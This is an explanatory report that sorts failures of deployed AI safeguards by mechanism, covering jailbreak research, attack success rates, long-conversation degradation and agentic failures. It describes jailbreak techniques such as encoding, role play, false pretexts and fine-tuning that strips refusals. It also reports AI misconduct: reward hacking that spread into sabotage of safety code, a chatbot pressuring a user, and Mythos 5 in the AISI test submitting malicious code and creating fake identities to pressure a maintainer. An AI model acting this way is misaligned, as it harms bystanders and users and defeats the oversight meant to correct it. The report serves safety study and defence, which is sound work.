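# How AI safety measures have failed after deployment: a classification by mechanism

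## What are the safeguards on a deployed AI model, and what counts as a failure?

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code in reply to a user's request and, in recent products, carries out tasks on a computer. Its developer usually wants it to answer some requests and not others, since knowledge of chemistry, for example, can be used for study or for poisoning someone. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure the developer adds to stop the model from causing harm. Public products rely mainly on four safeguards. Safety training, which takes place before release, rewards the model for harmless and honest behaviour. Refusal tuning, a part of safety training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller systems that scan messages to and from the model and block those they score as harmful. A system prompt is a set of standing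 instructions that a product's operator places before the user's conversation.

All of these safeguards can fail. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. Some failures involve a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Others happen without an attacker, such as when a chatbot fails to discourage a user who talks about self-harm.

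### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a consumer chatbot to find security holes in a program. This request is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The program's owner needs the answer to fix the holes, but an intruder could use it to break in.

The system prompt is text that the operator's software places before the user's words, and the model processes both together. Operators write it in ordinary language and can change it without retraining the model, so it suits product-specific rules and quick fixes. How reliably the model follows it depends on training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, describes training that steers a model to prioritize system-level safety rules over other requests.

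Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model that the company released to the public in September 2026, reports that adding a system prompt reduced harmful replies. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Graders marked 5.33% of the replies as harmful when the model had no system prompt, and 0.47% when it had a near-final version of the prompt from the company's own chat site. Refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The grading was deliberately strict, and Anthropic ran both tests without its classifiers, so the figures apply to the model and its prompt rather than the whole product.

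Next, an input classifier checks the request. Developers build these classifiers in several ways, which the Frontier Model Forum compares by cost. A prompted classifier is an ordinary language model instructed to label text as harmful or not. It is easy to set up but expensive to run on every message. A trained classifier takes longer to make because the developer has to write rules for what is permitted and forbidden, generate example conversations of both kinds, and train a model to tell them apart. A probe is much simpler and cheaper. It detects patterns in the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed as the model processes text. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version.

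On Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic. Conversations that look related to cybersecurity go to a trained classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and added attacks from its own automated testers. The safeguards allow a search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but block the same search in a compiled program, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

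No classifier setting blocks every harmful request and allows every harmless one. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls this range the safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but annoys more legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

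If the request passes, the model answers, answers in part or declines, depending on its training. An output classifier then checks the reply, because an innocent-looking question can draw a harmful answer. Some systems run this check while the model is still writing. If the classifier flags a reply, the product may withhold or change it, end the session, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. At Microsoft, authorised employees assess flagged content from the Azure OpenAI Service. The Frontier Model Forum considers human reviewers harder to exploit than automated checks in the near term, but says human review is slow, hard to scale and intrusive for users.

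The last layer of safeguards is account monitoring. Developers keep logs and search them for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a harmful project spread over many ordinary-looking questions. They can then close the account or, in severe cases, report the user to the police. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes two drawbacks: some misuse is difficult to detect this way, and enforcement can hinder useful safety research. Monitoring also tends to catch misuse after the model has replied.

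Developers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. The developer's full set of layers comes only with hosted products. A person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run and alter, gets only the safeguards trained into those parameters, without the developer's system prompt, classifiers or account logs.

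### What safety training changes and what it leaves in place

A model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of numerical parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. To predict a chemistry textbook well, the parameters have to encode a good deal of chemistry. The resulting model has broad abilities but no particular tendency to refuse harmful questions, which it continues like any other text.

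Safety training starts from that model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies, their preferences become a reward signal, and further training shifts the model towards replies that receive higher rewards. In a newer variant, another AI system does much of the comparing, using written principles. The Frontier Model Forum counts Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" and OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" as examples. Refusal tuning is the part of safety training in which the right reply is to decline.

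These procedures do not find and erase dangerous knowledge. The training signal depends on the reply, so a model can satisfy it by changing how it replies to certain requests while its knowledge of chemistry stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that current methods modify surface-level behaviour without altering underlying capabilities. For example, when Anthropic's tests asked Fable 5.1 for an injection dose of an illegal drug, the model declined to name one but used related knowledge to describe in detail how to make an injection safer.

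Classifiers leave capability intact more obviously, because they are separate from the model. Anthropic sells the same parameters to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, with looser ones. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against a Firefox component that testers had stripped of some of its usual protections. Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8 on such tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers instead when the classifiers flag a request. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November 2026 versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

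Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the pretraining data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. Filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to Bengio and colleagues, and sorting datasets of this size is costly and error-prone. Filtering is also hard to apply to dual-use knowledge, since the biology behind a vaccine overlaps with the biology behind a pathogen. Unlearning may be fairly easy to reverse. Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that leave the capability in the model, so someone who gets past them may reach most of what the model can do.

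### When a safeguard has failed

A failure after deployment means that a safeguard in place on a released system did not do what its developer intended. This definition excludes several things that news reports often also call failures.

A safeguard that was never built does not count as a failed one. If a company buys access to a model and writes no safety instructions, a harmful answer may be a failure of the model's safety training, but not of the system prompt, because there was no safeguard there to fail.

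A flaw that the developer finds and repairs before release also falls outside the definition. Anthropic found before launch that Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It reported that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Any remaining part of the problem that reached users against Anthropic's intention would count as a failure.

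The hardest exclusion to judge is harm that the policy allowed. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is clearly not a failure, because Anthropic does not try to prevent it and publishes those prompts itself. A harder case arose before the release of Fable 5.1, when the testing firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in every case the model had answered requests that its policy permits, although in four of them the testers obtained a working exploit after a weaker model supplied critical steps. By the developer's standard no safeguard failed, but an intruder could still use such an exploit. Because the developer both sets the policy and judges the breaks, a permissive policy can make its record look clean, and any count of failures should be read alongside the policy.

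A safeguard can also fail with little or no harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

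Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed nothing special, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It said the request fell inside the safety margin, among tasks that the classifiers block only out of caution. That is a good argument that the danger was small, but the classifiers should still have blocked the request and did not, so the episode counts as a failure, if a minor one. Anthropic treated it as something to fix and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. This account comes from the company with the most at stake, though it reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

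Severity therefore needs its own measure. A draft scale from Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools (often called uplift), how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Uplift changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as serious then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

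### What the evidence can show

Real incidents are the best evidence that a safeguard failed in the sense that matters to the public, because they involve actual users, the product as sold and sometimes an identifiable victim. They are poor evidence of how often safeguards fail, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar attempts were stopped, and successful misuse that no one noticed goes unreported. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses as limited, and add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

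The next strongest evidence comes from outside tests of live products, including covert tests by the GAO. A tester who gets a harmful answer from a product on sale has shown that the complete set of safeguards can fail for someone with that much skill and time. This does not establish whether criminals are doing the same. Tests under contract to the developer are somewhat weaker evidence because the developer picks the testers and publishes the results, but they can involve serious effort. Trajectory Labs, for example, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests.

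Laboratory experiments are the strongest evidence about causes, because researchers can switch one safeguard off, hold the rest constant and see what changes, which no incident allows. They are the weakest evidence about the public record, and their conditions are often artificial. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the estimates err on the side of caution. An ordinary user may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure found under those conditions. A test that finds no failure is informative only if the testers adapted their attack as the safeguards responded. A static test, which replays fixed attacks, shows that a safeguard stops those attacks but gives little evidence that it would stop variations of them. The figure of over 99% for Anthropic's new classifier concerns one specific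 technique and has this limit.

### Attack success rate and universal jailbreaks

The most common measure in this research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which a technique gets the model to answer. The rate per request can differ greatly from the rate per attempt. For example, if testers try each of ten harmful requests ten times and six of the 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. The rate per request is 60% if the six successes fall on six different requests, but 10% if they all fall on the same one.

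The success rate per request can be much higher than the rate per attempt because people can repeat a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 6%, that chance is about 46% after ten attempts and 95% after fifty. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time and refuse others only sometimes, but repeated attempts still raise the overall chance of success. The rate per attempt describes what happens to someone who tries once, so the rate per request is a better guide to the prospects of someone who keeps trying, provided the study also states how many attempts it allowed.

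Even a high success rate per request can overstate the danger if each success required a new trick. Under Anthropic's threat model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an attacker would need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. An attacker whose jailbreak unlocks only one answer still has most of the work to do, and each new attempt is another chance to be detected. This is why universal jailbreaks, single reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, are a particular concern. Studies set the threshold for "most" differently, and Anthropic's draft scale treats universality as a matter of degree, with a score of zero for a technique that works on only one vulnerability. A report of a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret unless it names the domain and gives the share of requests for which the technique obtained an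 answer.

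## How can the failures be sorted by mechanism?

An attack success rate measures how often a safeguard fails, but not why. Developers need to know why because different failures need different repairs. For example, a classifier that cannot read an encoded request needs a different repair from a system prompt that an employee edited badly.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreaks. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. If a prompt combines a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that rule out a refusal, the model has to go against either its instruction-following training or its safety training, and sometimes it complies with the harmful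 request.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn skills that safety training doesn't cover. For instance, it may learn to read encoded text without being trained to refuse harmful requests written that way.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of presenting harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both released that spring. They started with 32 requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. GPT-4 answered one of these when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. With the best single method, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude 84%, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of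 these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

Control prompts provide better evidence for the proposed causes than high success rates alone. GPT-4 answered 25% of the 32 requests when one method gave it rules that discouraged refusals, and none when the researchers reversed the rules but kept the format. This evidence is still indirect, because outsiders could not inspect either model's training. The two causes also do not sort the cases into separate groups, since the most effective prompts exploited both.

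Claude v1.3 refused every request framed as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that approach, but other jailbreaks still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that patching individual jailbreaks was not enough and that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and they argued that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The success rates are now out of date because developers have since added classifiers around their strongest models. The Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that better safeguards have pushed attackers towards more complex jailbreaks.

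### What later work kept and changed

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still divide attacks by these two causes. The second paper counts a claim that the request is for research as a case of competing objectives. This stretches the term, which now covers both awkward formatting rules and lies about the user's purpose.

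*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps competing objectives and mismatched generalization as causes, but defines them by regions of the training data. Competing objectives arise where examples of helpful and harmful replies overlap, and mismatched generalization arises in the parts of pretraining that the safety examples never reach. The paper adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful topics that safety training covers too thinly to withstand small changes to the prompt, and a mixed class for attacks that combine weaknesses. The distinction between thin coverage and none is sensible in principle, but would be hard to apply without access to the training data.

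Other researchers sort by what the attacker does. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups prompts into seven families, including persuasion and encoding, to help software detect them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, divides jailbreaks into smaller building blocks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Wei's two causes as manual jailbreak methods, alongside attacks generated by a computer search or another model.

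NIST's wider scheme sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. This suits a security team working out who could attack its product and how. But it leaves out failures that cause harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot mishandling a conversation with a distressed user.

### Schemes built on incident reports

Incident databases include these failures. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes different ways to sort the same public reports. One scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm. Another, from MIT, records who or what was responsible and whether the harm was intended. A third, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), is used to identify technical causes.

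Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 incidents by harm, by who suffered it and by what went wrong. They recorded a failure of safety guardrails in 13 incidents and weakness against adversarial prompting in 19, compared with 198 cases of malicious use. Public reports are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. Li and colleagues suggest that companies have little incentive to publish guardrail problems, and a malicious user may have defeated a safeguard without any report mentioning it. The guardrail category also does not distinguish between reasons for failure.

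GMF, introduced in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), comes closer to sorting failures by mechanism. Experts inferred causes from public reports and marked each label as known or only potential. The most common known cause in the database is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page. But few of the classified systems were chatbots, which account for 18 incidents by known purpose, compared with 37 for autonomous driving.

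The label an incident gets depends heavily on the classification scheme. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court penalised two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Li and colleagues treat such incidents as both hallucination by the model and improper use by the lawyer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) files the case under safety and compliance, because a high-stakes use lacked a check on the output. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies what people reportedly did after an incident, so here it would classify the penalty. In the sense used in this report, the case is not a safeguard failure if nobody had built a check on the citations.

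### Six mechanisms and the order in which to test for them

The scheme used here compares the conditions in which a safeguard worked with those in which it failed, and asks what differed. Wei's two causes are too narrow for this purpose. They concern safety training, and Wei's attacker could only send messages, not retrain the model or change the operator's instructions. The six possible answers, in the order to consider them, are these:

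1. Further training. Someone trained the finished model on new data after the developer had put the safeguard in place. NIST's taxonomy includes fine-tuning attacks that remove refusals. The damage can also go beyond refusals: the blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, describes a model that, after training on insecure code, gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

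2. A change or conflict in the operator's instructions or product. The operator edited the system prompt or altered the product, or other text conflicted with the operator's instructions. NIST notes that models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which allows a user's text to override a system prompt.

3. Disguised input. Someone altered the wording or encoding of a request so that the safeguard did not recognise it. Classifiers are vulnerable too. Zhu and colleagues report that the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evaded them almost completely.

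4. False pretext. The request was readable, but its stated purpose or author was untrue. Role play belongs here when the fiction is a cover for getting real instructions. The most effective role-play prompt in Wei's tests worked on 75% of the 32 requests for GPT-4.

5. A gain in capability. The model could do something harmful that an earlier or weaker model could not, and the safeguard had not kept up.

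6. An unfamiliar situation. None of the above applies, but the conversation or task differed from those on which the developer had trained or tested the safeguard. No attacker is necessary.

Greater capability can also remove an unintended safeguard. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse and therefore less useful to an attacker. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reported this effect for many attacks based on mismatched generalization and suggested that it might fade in more capable models. Zhu and colleagues later measured the loss across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%. The researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe.

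The order starts with changes to the model or product, which the developer or operator can usually check in their records. Disguises and pretexts come next because they are visible in the request, although an investigator may need outside evidence to show that a stated purpose was false. Gains in capability come after these because judging them requires a comparison with another model. Unfamiliar situations come last because the category is so broad that it would absorb most of the others if it came first. A disguised request, for example, is also an unfamiliar situation.

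Many failures have several causes. The main cause is the difference that, if undone while everything else stayed the same, would have restored the safeguard. If this is true of several differences, or of none, the main cause is whichever comes first in the list, and the others count as contributing causes.

The table marks each pair of mechanism and safeguard for which the studies above document a failure. A failure of refusals counts under both safety training and refusal tuning.

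| Mechanism | Safety training | Refusal tuning | Classifiers | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes, including conduct beyond refusals | Yes | – | – |
| Change or conflict in instructions or product | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Disguised input | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| False pretext | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Gain in capability | Yes | Yes | Argued, not tested | – |
| Unfamiliar situation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mechanism uncertain | – |

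A dash means that these studies report no such failure, which is not evidence that the safeguard held. For example, Wei and colleagues ran most of their GPT-4 tests with a one-line system prompt with no safety rules, so those tests could not show whether a protective prompt would have failed.

Two of the classifier entries have weaker support than the rest. For gains in capability, Wei and colleagues argue that a filter less able than the model it protects will miss requests that only the model can read, but they did not test such a filter. For unfamiliar situations, the evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), in which two classifiers answered harmful prompts instead of labelling them in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. The suggested explanation is that both began as general-purpose assistants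 and that the framing of certain prompts brought the old behaviour back. Unusual framing could make this an unfamiliar situation, but some of the prompts may also have involved a false pretext.

### Three cases sorted

Fine-tuning a model on harmless questions and answers can make it stop refusing harmful requests. Yongzx cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues that found this effect. The mechanism is further training, even if nobody meant to weaken the safeguard, because the user's request hasn't changed and going back to the original model would restore the refusals.

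In another case, from Wei's tests, GPT-4 answered 53% of the 32 harmful requests when the researchers replaced its ordinary system prompt with one describing a malicious character, but none when they put the same description in the user's message. Only the description's position changed, so the failure belongs under the operator's instructions, even though a fictional character might suggest a false pretext.

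The encoded requests in the same study fit two categories. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, compared with 3% when the researchers asked plainly, so the failure fits disguised input. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not understand them, so the failure also fits a gain in capability. Either removing the encoding or going back to the weaker model would have prevented most of the harmful answers. By the rule above, disguised input is the main cause and the gain in capability is a contributing one. Someone forecasting failures could reasonably put capability first, since this encoding was little use to an attacker until a model could read it.

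### What the scheme handles badly

The scheme assumes that something differed between the cases where a safety measure worked and those where it failed, but sometimes nothing outside the model did. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes cases in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, recognise a request as risky and answer it anyway. For every model studied, over 55% of these cases were of a type called "Warning", in which the model identifies the danger but does not treat it as a reason to refuse. Under the scheme, these failures would have to count as unfamiliar situations, although the model may have met many similar requests in training.

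Naming one main cause per incident also oversimplifies the record. Pittaras and McGregor report an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents that experts classified with GMF. Across the scheme, about 51% of the labels were only "potential", because outsiders seldom know exactly what went wrong inside a company's system.

Different readers may also sort the same case differently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, and mechanism may be easier or harder to judge than severity. Nobody has yet run a similar test of the six categories used here, so another careful reader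 could dispute the label on a borderline case.

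## Why does safety training stop working in unfamiliar situations?

In safety training, a model has to infer the general rule the developer has in mind from examples, so it may learn something narrower.

Suppose every refusal in the training data answers a short question in English. A model that refuses all harmful requests would do perfectly on this data, but so would a model that refuses only short English questions on certain topics. Training cannot favour the better model, because the two behave identically on every example. They differ only outside the training data, for instance when the request is in Swahili or comes after two hours of conversation, or when the harmful act is a command typed into a computer. Such a difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. Mismatched generalization, one of the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed, occurs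 under such a shift.

Models usually generalise much better than this worst case. No two conversations are identical, so a model that had learned nothing beyond its examples would fail constantly. But a developer cannot infer from good results on familiar chats how far the good behaviour extends, and an average can hide the places where it stops. Suppose 99% of the conversations in a test set are short and the model fails in 0.1% of them, while the other 1% are very long and it fails in 20%. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%, but someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every night still faces the 20% rate.

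### Language and phrasing

A change of language was among the first shifts that researchers measured. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 refused nearly all harmful requests in English but answered most of them in at least one language with little text online. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that several leading models often answered harmful requests reworded as questions about the past.

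In the past-tense study, further training on data that included refusals of past-tense requests largely fixed the problem. Developers can therefore close a known gap by adding the right examples, but the next unexpected wording may need its own.

Translating a request to avoid a refusal counts as disguised input in this classification. If someone writes in Zulu because they speak it, and the model refuses harmful requests less reliably in Zulu, the failure counts as an unfamiliar situation.

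Developers have since widened their tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages, and under 1% of its replies were harmful when it had a system prompt. That is far better than the results from 2023, but the figure combines all seven languages, so the rate could be higher in one of them. The test also left out many languages that users speak.

Rewording a prompt can still defeat safety training, at least in models without their surrounding safeguards. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests in which the technology company Cisco gave each of 15 proprietary models 2,006 adversarial prompts. Prompts of the type Cisco calls "soft paraphrase" succeeded 29.21% of the time, the second-highest rate of any type. Cisco deliberately included prompts that tend to work, and it tested the models without product system prompts or content filters. The figure therefore applies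 to hard cases and is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording defeats a finished product.

### Long conversations

A chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the hundredth message, the conversation may be unlike anything in the model's safety training, and any earlier lapse is part of the pattern the model continues.

Microsoft ran into this problem in February 2023, when it gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, the chatbot declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it into a tone the company had not intended. It then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limit kept users within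 the range where the model already behaved acceptably, but did not improve its behaviour in longer conversations. Microsoft began relaxing the limit within days.

OpenAI described a similar weakness in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers, a second layer of protection, had missed some content because they underestimated how serious it was.

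The statement appeared as the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. According to the article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Raine, six times more often than he did. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be correct, and a safeguard that worked many times and then failed would fit OpenAI's own description of the problem. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in California in November 2025.

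Chatbots can also fail early in a conversation. In late 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested would help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity and Meta AI had the highest rates, assisting in 100% and 97% of responses, according to the security association ASIS International. CCDH's chief executive said a user could go from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes. Several of the companies say they have changed their products since the tests.

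Rates near 100% suggest that some of these products had little protection to begin with. The rates alone don't show how much the gradual build-up mattered. That would require testing the same requests without it.

Cisco's tests come closer to such a comparison. Besides the single prompts, Conley and Chang analysed 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversation for GPT-5.4, from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, success rates were two to ten times higher in conversation, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

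Longer exchanges did not weaken every model. The attack success rate against Amazon's Nova Lite fell from about 64% to 29%. The two halves of the study also used different attacks, so the number of messages was not the only difference between them. Among the five main strategies, role play had the highest success rate, at 29.89%, and Crescendo, which escalates gradually, had the lowest, at 20.04%. If length alone weakened safeguards, gradual escalation should have done better. Much of the increase may instead come from letting attackers see a refusal and try something else.

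These rates are per attack, and each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer could be considerably higher. However, the models were tested without the filters of a finished product. Turning on reasoning, a product setting, cut the success rate of attacks in conversation with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%.

OpenAI has tried to close the gap with more training. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that teaches the model to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe,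 or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

The company also addressed warning signs that appear in separate conversations. A specially trained model now writes short notes about serious safety concerns, and ChatGPT can use them when the same person starts a new chat. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports improvements across conversations of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The notes give the chatbot information that safety training alone could not supply.

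### Acting as an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Refusal tuning mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it may not stop an agent from choosing a harmful step while carrying out a legitimate request.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers published a clear example of the gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied reward hacking, or getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, including attempts to sabotage safety research code.

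The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. It also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which kept the cheating from leading to other misconduct. Anthropic never released this laboratory model, so the experiment shows that the gap between chat and agentic behavior can occur, but not how common it is in products.

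A more serious case came from a government test in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The models were asked to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

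In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident is strong evidence about safety training, which was still in place, but this report does not count it as a failure of a deployed system because AISI had removed a layer of protection that the public products have.

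The set-up contributed because AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or leave outsiders alone, and because a mistake in some task descriptions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the task in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), compared what models did with what they said when asked. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the agent had been using and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the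 task. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This is close to a model refusing in chat and complying as an agent, although the researchers asked for a judgement and did not ask the model to carry out an attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

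Lack of ability does not seem to explain Mythos 5's behaviour. It often justified continuing the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave invalid reasons for this more often than less capable Claude models did. All of the clearly invalid reasons supported continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

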